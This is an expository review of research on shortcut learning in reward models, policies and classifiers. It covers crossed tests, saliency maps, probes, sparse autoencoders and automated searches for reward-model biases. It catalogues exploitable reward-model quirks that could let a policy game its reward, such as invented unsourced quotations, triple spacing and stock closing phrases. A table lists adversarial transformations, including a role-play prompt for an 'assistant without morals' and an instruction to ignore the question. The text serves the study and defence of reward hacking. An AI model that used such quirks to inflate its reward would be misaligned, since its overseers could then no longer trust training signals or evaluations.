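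Recent papers often report only the average. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for its best system, slightly below the older Skywork model's 92.8%. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its criteria before choosing. Neither paper's main results separate easy pairs from hard ones, so a reader can't tell how much either model depends on style.

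*Patterning in Practice* shows how much an average can conceal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave each training comparison a weight, chosen to make the reward model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. Over five training runs, mean accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall score went from 66.9% to 66.4%. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the new weights did nothing. (They did use losses on RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the benchmark is not an independent test of the method.)

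Three of the Skywork models in the table are also among the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Those models lost accuracy on school mathematics when the right solution was the long one, but on RM-Bench they lose accuracy when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. The two results can both be true, because RM-Bench also varies formatting and covers other kinds of question. But a developer who ran only one of the tests would have misjudged the direction of the models' bias.

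Reward models with higher benchmark scores may also train better policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, across several tasks, and found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark score and policy performance (p = 0.07). The correlation was 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark without style controls. With only four reward models, these results are only suggestive.

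### Margin shifts and flips

Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, and the margin can be tiny. In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 points. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19 to 4.66.

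Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure effects of this kind while a reward model is training. They edit the preferred answer to remove a possible cue, for instance by stripping out Markdown or cutting repetition, and leave the rejected answer alone. If m is the reward margin before the edit and m′ the margin after it, then

- margin shift = |m − m′|
- flip = 1 if m′ < 0, and 0 otherwise
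- sensitivity = average margin shift + μ × average flip

where the averages run over all the edits of one answer and μ sets how heavily flips count. In their experiments, the comparison then gets a training weight of 1 − sensitivity, or 0.1 if that is larger.

Suppose the margin is 0.5, and two edits change it to 0.3 and −0.1. The shifts are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. Only the second edit flips the sign, so the flip rate is 0.5. If μ is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so this comparison counts half as much as usual.

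These measures need adjusting before they can serve as a test. The absolute value doesn't show whether the cue helped or hurt the preferred answer, so a tester should also report the signed average of m − m′. Margin shifts also depend on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles the shifts without changing any ranking. A true flip rate counts only the comparisons whose winner changes, but the flip formula counts every comparison the model gets wrong after the edit, including those it already got wrong before.

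On RM-Bench, the new weights raised accuracy on hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on easy pairs changed by no more than 0.2 points, whereas in *Patterning in Practice* it fell as accuracy on hard pairs rose. The results have no error margins, however, and the smaller model is still 41 points less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

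Accuracy on hard pairs depended heavily on when Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities. Computing them once, before training, gave 38.5%, which is worse than ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and recomputing them at shorter and shorter intervals raised accuracy steadily to 50.0%. Their explanation is that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the decision rule in which the shortcut appears, so its scores identify the wrong comparisons. If that is right, tests on a base model or an early checkpoint are a poor guide to the finished model, and any further training calls for a new test.

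### Twenty-eight ways to change a comparison

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to comparisons from RewardBench and tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of that benchmark. Some transformations insert the text into a fixed template, some imitate natural noise such as typing errors, and some target code, mathematics or safety.

They mainly count changes in ranking, because a change in score may be justified. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer makes it slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher. The table shows some of the largest losses, each for the most affected model.

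| Transformation | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|
| Code: comment "bad" on every line of the right program, "good" on every line of the wrong one | 96% → 10% |
| Safety: a role-play prompt asks for an assistant without morals | 91% → 8% |
| Code: the wrong program follows the right one, and vice versa | 93% → 15% |
| The question is in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places | 92% → 19% |
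| The right answer precedes the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 87% → 44% |
| Mathematics: the two answers swap formats | 95% → 73% |

The smallest loss in the table, on RewardBench's mathematics problems, may be the best evidence of a shortcut. In these problems, every right answer has its result in a box and every wrong answer has it under a heading. Exchanging the two formats makes a proper crossed test, because the cue then favors the wrong answer. After the exchange, the scores of right answers fell and those of wrong answers rose, which suggests that part of the original 95% came from the format. Confirming the shortcut would also require evidence that boxes went with right answers in the model's training data.

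The collapse on commented code is harder to interpret, because a comment is a claim about the program and a reader might give it some weight. Wu and colleagues included a control in which both programs carry the comment "bad", and the model that had fallen to 10% scored 90%. Odd comments alone had little effect, so the collapse came from the contrast between the two programs' comments.

The cipher makes the question hard to read, which would explain a fall to about 50% but not a fall to 19%. Presumably, the model was scoring a feature of the answers themselves that often appears in the wrong one.

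Milder edits did less harm, but paraphrasing still lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Among the seven reward models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original comparisons no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### When the edit is at fault

A renderer can change one luminance and leave every other setting alone, but editing one attribute of a text can change others. Making an answer clearer, for instance, may also change its length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, regard a perfect counterfactual answer as unattainable and use approximations written by a language model. The "normal" pairs in RM-Bench are also not quite matched in length. Even among detailed plain-text chat answers, the wrong ones average 406 tokens and the right ones 351.

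Automatic checks catch only some of the damage that editing does to an answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues require an edited answer to keep at least 55% of its tokens, or 85% in mathematics and 75% in code, where every number must also be kept. An edit that deleted the word "not" from a long answer would pass. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information.

A better check is to have people read a sample of the edits. If 5% of the edits spoiled the answer and the flip rate is 12%, then at least 7% of the comparisons flipped even though the edit hadn't spoiled the answer. The test can still be informative with imperfect edits, as long as the tester knows roughly what share of them spoiled the answer.

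An edited input may also be strange in itself, like the hand-made gridworld images without a goal, which the original task could never produce. The usual defence is a control edit that is just as strange but favours neither answer, such as the comment "bad" on both programs or the moving cube.

A harder problem is that the tester has to think of the cue. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, so a score of 93.5% on its hard pairs is no evidence about flattery or the order of options. Srivastava and colleagues assume that such cues are numerous and mostly unknown, and part of their training method works without naming them. They pair two existing answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat the answers as tied. The same method could serve as a test, because a large margin between two equally irrelevant answers would suggest that the model is scoring something other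 than relevance. The test would not identify what the model is scoring, and the mismatched question and answers are an unusual input.

Finally, a model can be sensitive to a cue without making errors because of it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for headings and 2 for correctness. Removing the headings from one answer always changes the margin, but a correct answer still outscores a wrong one. The sensitivity therefore does no damage if the reward model only has to tell right from wrong. But between two correct answers that are otherwise equal, the one with headings always scores higher, so a policy trained on these scores will learn to add them. Wu and colleagues found transformations that hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot, and they warn that this could destabilise reinforcement learning.

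A reward model can also pass a test of margin shifts without being accurate, since one that gave every answer the same score would pass. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, the average drop in accuracy caused by editing one set of difficult chat comparisons shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But accuracy on the unedited comparisons fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, though the model still did better than the standard one on the edited comparisons.

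The harm a shortcut does in a simulated user also depends on what the simulation is used for. A grey background may slow an agent's pointing by the same amount on two competing layouts. A designer can then trust the agent's comparison of the layouts but not its pointing times.

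## Saliency maps, probes and other views inside the model

Crossed tests work only for cues that somebody has thought of, so developers often look inside the model, hoping to see what it relies on. For models that work with images, the usual tool is the saliency map.

### Two ways to draw a saliency map

To make a gradient map, a program takes one output of the network, such as the score a policy gives to the action "move left". For each pixel, it computes how fast the score would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter, and colours the pixel by the size of the result. An occlusion map uses larger changes. The program covers or blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how much the score changed, then restores the patch and repeats this for the next one.

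Gradient and occlusion maps can disagree. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where a and b are the brightnesses of two pixels, 0.1 and 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the first pixel looks more important in the gradient map, but blacking out each pixel in turn lowers the score by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second looks more important in the occlusion map. An occlusion map also depends on what replaces the patch, so covering a black target with black changes nothing, even if the policy relies heavily on the target.

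Both maps can miss a feature when another feature alone would produce the same score. Let c be 1 if the cue is present and t be 1 if the task feature is present, and let the score be c + t, capped at 1. In a training image both are present, so the score is 1 and stays at 1 if either feature changes slightly or disappears. Both maps are therefore blank, even though the network uses both features. Shortcut learning creates this situation because the cue and the task feature agree throughout training.

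### The score in Amidar

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims. Forty explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. This suggests that the agent uses the score to keep its place in a memorised route. They froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. Play worsened to differing degrees, typically because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. For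 maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

The map did highlight something that mattered, since changing the score hurt the agent's performance. But it gave little indication of how much each change would hurt, or of what the agent used the score for. The experiment doesn't settle how the agent used the score either. An agent that had never seen a score of 3,000 at the start of a game might fail simply because the screen was unfamiliar.

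The other two explanations did worse. In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks was highly salient, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, saliency at the gap fell for shifts in one direction and rose for shifts in the other, so it depended on where the gap was. They measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so this weakens the evidence for aiming but doesn't show that the agent doesn't aim. In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, but this was mostly the viewer's impression. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

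Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it. A map can suggest that an agent uses the displayed score, but confirming this requires changing the display and measuring the agent's behaviour, as Michaud and colleagues did when they removed the score from Seaquest.

### When nobody knows the cue

A saliency map might still be useful if it reliably suggested the right hypothesis. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training images. They classed a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of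 the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Maps highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that did not. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On dog photographs, plain gradient maps averaged 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. The best of the four methods averaged 0.88 and 0.81, respectively. The tag's high contrast may be enough to make it stand out in a map. No method reliably indicated the blurred background as a cue.

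They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, and warned some of them that the model might rely on a spurious cue. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who saw saliency maps, whether or not they had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a method that tests a concept the user names in advance, which requires knowing what to look for.

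*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes this pessimistic conclusion, arguing from a comparison of models with and without a planted cue that some kinds of explanation may be effective even when the cue is unknown. The explanations may therefore contain the information needed to detect a cue, but a developer with one suspect model usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the suspect model with two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. They divide every image into regions, rank the regions by each model's average saliency, and combine the ranks over the test set. If the suspect model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's more than the balanced model's does, the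 suspect model may be using the attribute. The method works for cues that people can't see, such as signs of sex in a brain scan. It requires a label for the suspected attribute, and Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a method that needs less prior knowledge. It estimates how much each prediction depends on an image and how much on the accompanying text, and flags predictions that depart from the model's usual balance. It detected every planted image cue and 73.8% of planted text cues, with no false alarms, but the test pools were tiny, with at most 15 inputs per group. The method might miss a cue found in nearly all the data, because relying on that cue would be part of the usual balance.

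### Reading a feature and using it

Unlike a saliency map, which concerns the input, a linear probe is applied to the activations h in one layer of the network. The tester records h for many inputs, labels each input by whether the feature of interest is present, and fits weights v and a constant b so that v·h + b is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. If this works on new inputs, the feature can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations.

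A model doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can recover. Suppose the model's internal representation h contains two numbers, the first tracking the task and the second tracking the cue, and the output is 3 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe will recover the cue perfectly, but the output is 6 whether h is (2, 5) or (2, −5). Achara and colleagues cite earlier clinical work in which models often encoded age or sex, but this didn't always lead to unfair predictions.

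To find out whether the model uses the feature, the tester has to change the activations and observe the output. If the output is a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, adding δv to h changes the output by δ(w·v). When w·v is zero, the feature can be read from the activations but doesn't affect the output. Fein and colleagues intervened in this way when they removed length directions from reward models. Earlier layers have no such simple formula, so the tester runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. These interventions can mislead too, since the altered activations may be unlike any that a real input produces.

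### A robot policy that keeps the cue but stops following it

Gerigk and colleagues studied both whether information can be read from robot policies and whether the policies use it. In their main experiment, they trained policies on two tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and swapped the viewpoints in the crossed test. They used seven policies and three sizes of viewpoint difference, for 21 combinations.

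For each combination they calculated an "action margin" from activations in the policy's last layer, at the positions where it produces actions. Let h be these activations in a crossed scene. Let c_task be their average over training scenes with the same instruction, and c_cue their average over training scenes with the same viewpoint. Then

action margin = (distance from h to c_task − distance from h to c_cue) / distance from c_task to c_cue.

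If h lies 8 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, the margin is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A positive margin means that the policy's internal state is closer to the one that used to accompany the cue than to the one that used to accompany the instruction. A negative margin means the reverse.

The margin had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy attempted the cue's task. Without ties, this would mean that the margin put about 92% of the pairs of combinations in the right order. The 21 combinations aren't independent, though, because they come from seven related policies on the same two tasks. Calculating the margin doesn't require running the robot, but it does require crossed scenes, so the tester must already know which cue to test.

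Gerigk and colleagues also looked for where the cue enters. They used attention knockout, which stops the action positions at one layer from receiving information from one source, such as the image or the instruction, and then recalculated the margin. If the margin falls, that source had been pushing the policy towards the cue. In all three policies they examined, the image pushed towards the cue in early layers. In later layers of SmolVLA, a small policy that never attempted the cue's task, the instruction pushed away from it. In the policies more prone to shortcuts, the instruction pushed away only weakly or pushed towards the cue too. The knockout is an intervention on the model, but it measures the effect on the margin rather than on the robot's behaviour.

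Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns during training to identify the task from the policy's visual features. The visual part of the policy receives the opposite training signal, so it learns to make the classifier fail. As a result, the visual features keep shifting, and the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task. The table shows results for the largest viewpoint difference, without and with scrubbing.

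| Policy | Success, viewpoints swapped | Attempts at the cue's task | Success, training viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three training runs, but in the third the policy still attempted the cue's task about 90% of the time, a difference the averages don't show. On a real robot, the researchers paired each of two placing tasks with a cup colour and a background. One policy went from 0% to 100% success when they broke the pairing, though they trained it only once per condition.

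After scrubbing, the policies mostly stopped following the cue, but linear probes could still consistently identify the task from the visual features. Anyone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that scrubbing had failed.

Another internal measure was misleading in the opposite direction. Gerigk and colleagues tried penalising attention from the action positions to the image. By their measure, the instruction then accounted for over 90% of the combined influence of instruction and cue on the policy's internal state. Yet π0 still attempted the cue's task 68% of the time, and π0.5 79%.

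Task scrubbing needs a task label for every demonstration. Its training loss doesn't need a label for the cue, but the researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by success on crossed scenes, which they could build only because they knew the cue. They also haven't tried it on more than two tasks at a time.

### Naming the features of a reward model

A probe finds only the feature that the tester has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without such labels. This second network approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, which it learns by training to reconstruct the original activations. Researchers or a language model then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give the direction a name, which is a hypothesis about what those texts have in common.

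Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly concerning safety. They looked for features whose activation differed most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated each one's relevance to safety, and they kept the 32 with the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time.

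To validate the features, Shi and colleagues used them to select training comparisons. They reversed the 5% of comparisons that most strongly favoured safe answers, as measured by the features, and retrained the smaller reward model. Its accuracy on safety fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. When they reversed a random 5% instead, accuracy on safety was 92.8%. The features evidently identify comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. But the experiment changed the training data and not the features, so it doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on them.

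The feature labels are less reliable. The top feature is labeled "harmful, explicit, or discriminatory" content, yet it is more active in the *preferred* answers. It may respond to refusals that discuss a harm, in which case the label describes the topic but not what the reward model scores highly.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model. Their model, SARM, discards the upper layers of a language model and calculates the reward as

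r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where each z is the activation of one feature and each w is a learned weight. There is then no doubt about whether a feature affects the score, because its contribution is exactly w times z. This costs little accuracy, if any. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model from the Skywork family.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested one safety feature by rescaling its weight. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed. Rescaling a weight only affects answers in which the feature is active, so the experiment shows that this feature is active mostly in good answers to safety questions. A feature that tracked stock refusal phrases might give the same result.

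GPT-4o named the features here as well, and at least one may have a simpler explanation. GPT-4o described one feature that raises the reward as covering scientific calculation and programming, but two of the three example texts printed for it end with a final answer in a box. The feature could track either mathematics or the box. Scoring the same solution with and without its box would help to show which, but the paper reports no such test.

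### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Choosing features because they separate two groups, then measuring the separation on the same data, tends to produce a high score. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, for example, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts, then selected the features that best separated the two groups. The groups formed clean clusters on these features, with a separation score of 0.79 out of 1, but the score on all 16,384 features was 0.005.

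The good attempts were also finished more often. 99% of them contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. A classifier that used only length, whether there was a boxed answer, and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached an average AUC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between splits of the data. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the good attempts from the bad ones.

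Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, but their results suggest that this is a little too strong. A classifier using word frequencies reached 0.84, and 0.83 after they removed digits and answer formatting, so the groups also differ in vocabulary. Researchers should still check a feature against such simple cues before calling it "good reasoning". Nagilla and colleagues didn't alter any features to see whether the model's answers changed.

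### Editing the reward head

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) intervene on the reward model itself. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed, in 13 categories. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good answers and GPT-5-mini added one specific flaw while keeping the length and structure. Law students then reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. Overall, eight reward models chose the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, but one chose it only 21.4% of the time when the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats.

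The edit changes the reward head, the list of weights w in a reward model's score w·h. For each of a model's three or four worst professional categories, the researchers take the training pairs that it ranks wrongly, average the difference in activations between the flawed and the good answer, and scale the result to length 1. If v is the only such direction, the new reward head is

w − α(w·v)v,

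and with several directions they subtract the part of w that lies in the space these span. For a linear head, this gives the same scores as removing the directions from the activations, which is what Fein and colleagues did.

An α of 1 removes the model's preference for the direction, and any higher value reverses it. For example, if w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0), an α of 1.25 gives (−0.5, 1). Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, depending on the model, so the edited models penalise what they used to reward and could mark down a good answer that lies in that direction.

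The edit raised accuracy for all eight models on new pairs from the chosen categories. The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points, although its per-model results average 24. Accuracy in the remaining categories rose for five models and fell for three, by up to 1.9 points. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +20.7 points, but the researchers had consulted RM-Bench when choosing α.

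Because the edit changes the model and the test pairs are new, this is good evidence that the directions affect the ranking. It is less clear what they represent. The categories are named after the flaws that people and GPT-5-mini wrote into the answers, but a direction may also include anything else that changed in the rewriting. To separate style from the rest, the researchers estimated a style direction by comparing long answers with short ones. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy in the chosen categories by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the rest of each flaw direction raised it by 5.3 points. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

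They infer that the flaws arise from directions that interact. But in a linear head, the contributions to a margin add up, and accuracy changes only when the total crosses zero. Suppose a good answer has a margin of −3, made up of −2 from style, −2 from the flaw and +1 from everything else. Removing either −2 leaves the margin at −1, which is still wrong, while removing both gives +1. The combined edit can therefore improve accuracy by more than the two separate edits added together, even without any interaction.

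The method needs labelled pairs and access to the model's weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train a policy on the edited scores, so we don't know whether one would learn to exploit another flaw.

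## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Designers must suspect a cue before they can run a crossed test for it, and few would have suspected the shade of grey behind a target. Several research groups have therefore used a language model to propose possible cues and a program to test each one.

### Proposing, rewriting and scoring

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built such a search for reward models. They used it on Skywork-V2-8B, which topped RewardBench 2 at the time and did well on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. They searched 20 topics separately, because a feature may raise the reward only in some settings. For example, adding a list raised the reward by 2.30 points in how-to guides but by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts.

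The search works as follows:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the scored answers and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores they show it, so it looks for what it takes to be flaws.
3. A rewriting model adds each feature to ordinary answers with as few other changes as possible.
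4. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the better one.
5. The program keeps the features that best combine a higher reward with the judge's disapproval. A language model then writes four variations on each, and the search returns to step 3.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward while the judge prefers the altered answer less than half the time. After five rounds, further tests with three rewriting models and a manual check left 17 candidates from 7 topics. On fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of these and one that failed. The ranges cover the three rewriting models.

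| Feature added | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
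| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.2 points gives the triple-spaced answer a 77% chance of winning. The search found this feature partly by luck. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors, which lowered the reward. The next variation was doubled words, which lowered it further, and the one after that was extra spacing, which raised it.

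The effect of triple spaces on the reward depended on the topic. They clearly raised it in 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it in 7, with changes ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average change across all 20 was only about 0.07 points, so a test on a general mix of prompts would probably have missed the effect.

This may not be a shortcut. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, and nobody has shown that preferred answers in the training data did. The reward model may instead give erratic scores to unfamiliar text. Wang and colleagues also note that a policy may never learn some of these habits, because its own answers are so different from the altered ones.

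The unsourced quotation is more worrying, because language models often invent details unprompted. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had printed a correction. The original answer was that the model had no information, and the altered one added a denial from an invented editor. The researchers then tested a broader feature they had written by hand, the presence of specific but false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time. The search had therefore found a special case of a wider bias, so developers have good reason to read the altered answers as well as the descriptions.

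### What the search misses

Wang and colleagues tested whether refining candidates helps. They compared proposing 320 candidates in total over five rounds, over three rounds with more variations in each, and all at once. In the six topics where any bias passed validation, five rounds generally did best and a single round worst. They ran each version only once, so this result is suggestive at most. But the triple spaces show how refinement can reach a feature that appears in none of the sampled answers.

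The researchers couldn't tell from the biases they found how many the search had missed, so they planted biases of their own to estimate its recall, the share of existing biases that it finds. They added a bonus to an ordinary reward model's scores for answers with one chosen feature, either an opening such as "Sure", section headers or a list. A second copy, with the bonus subtracted, served as the judge, and they added random noise to both copies. They then counted how often the search's first step proposed the planted feature.

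The language model proposed the feature most often when some sampled answers had it and others lacked it. It could also propose the feature when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise, so it must have been relying partly on its own expectations. Stock openings, headers and lists are well-known biases, so recall on them may overstate recall on something as odd as triple spacing. The estimates are also rough because each rests on ten attempts, and 7 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The experiment covered only the first step, so the recall of the full search is unknown.

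Recall matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a serious bias nobody has named. If the search finds such biases 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

This kind of search also can't identify a cue that nobody can describe. The pneumonia network could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, but it is hard to say what in the X-rays it used to do so. Sparse autoencoders could in principle help, since they find features without needing a description first, but Wang and colleagues had less success with them in early experiments.

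### A cue in the data and a cue in use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the training data instead of a model's scores. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. A program then runs this code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It selected 10 of the 625 proposed patterns.

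A classifier might ignore these patterns even though they are in the data. To test whether it uses a pattern, a language model removes the pattern from examples without changing the relation between the sentences, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. For example, sentence pairs that shared more than two words were more often labeled "follows", and removing this overlap lowered the probability of that label by 15 percentage points. BERT, an older language model trained as a classifier, used 9 of the 10 patterns, and its successor RoBERTa used 6. Both had trained on the same data, so examining the data alone could not have shown which patterns each would use.

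Ravuru and Srivastava also stress that the strongest pattern in the data, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test on both classifiers. The pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. But failing the test is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, slightly more than for two patterns that BERT did use. It also appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

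When several patterns occur together, the edit usually removes them all, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. The method also cannot distinguish patterns that are irrelevant to the task from relevant ones. On online comments labeled as toxic or not, it showed that classifiers used the names of ethnic and religious groups, which is a serious fault. But it also listed words like "idiot" and "stupid", which arguably do make a comment toxic.

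Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the data stage to RewardBench 2. In its safety questions, an apologetic refusal always had the same label, so a reward model could get those comparisons right by scoring the apology. They didn't test any reward models, so we don't know whether any do this.

The simulated users depended on background luminance, but searching the data would not have revealed this, because the background never varied during an agent's training and so could not correlate with reward.

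In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether a reward model uses a cue by both adding and removing it. Their explainer is a language model that is given two answers, is told which one scored higher, and names a behaviour that might account for the difference. A rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then train the explainer to favour explanations that pass this test over those that fail it.

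On one reward model, this training raised the pass rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass. More than half of the explanations still fail after training, so a developer should treat each one as a hypothesis.

He et al. derived six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. They rewrote rejected answers to contain these features and trained the reward model further on the results. Accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. On another benchmark for judges' biases, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with the rewritten answers and by 1.1 with ordinary data, which is better evidence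 that targeting the six biases helped.

### When the judge shares the bias

The search by Wang and colleagues reports a feature only if the judge prefers responses without it. If the judge favors padding as much as the reward model does, the search will miss it. The search also omits features that don't affect the judge's preference, such as "Hope this helps!", although a policy trained on the reward model's scores could easily learn to add the phrase. This gap is significant because an irrelevant cue shouldn't affect a good judge's preference. The search can also report a feature that isn't a flaw. The judge usually preferred responses without the advice to see a mental health professional, but some people would find that advice considerate.

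Language-model judges have biases of their own. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for them automatically in seven models. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each comparison to include a known bias, and the judge under test chooses an answer and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, it must explain its reasoning further. The teacher reads these explanations, names new biases and uses them to rewrite another set of comparisons. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten set than on the original, the method adds the bias to the list.

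The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per model, and these raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average. Both figures are probably too high. A bias counted as confirmed if it increased errors by any amount, so a harmless rewrite could pass by chance, and the average includes only biases that passed.

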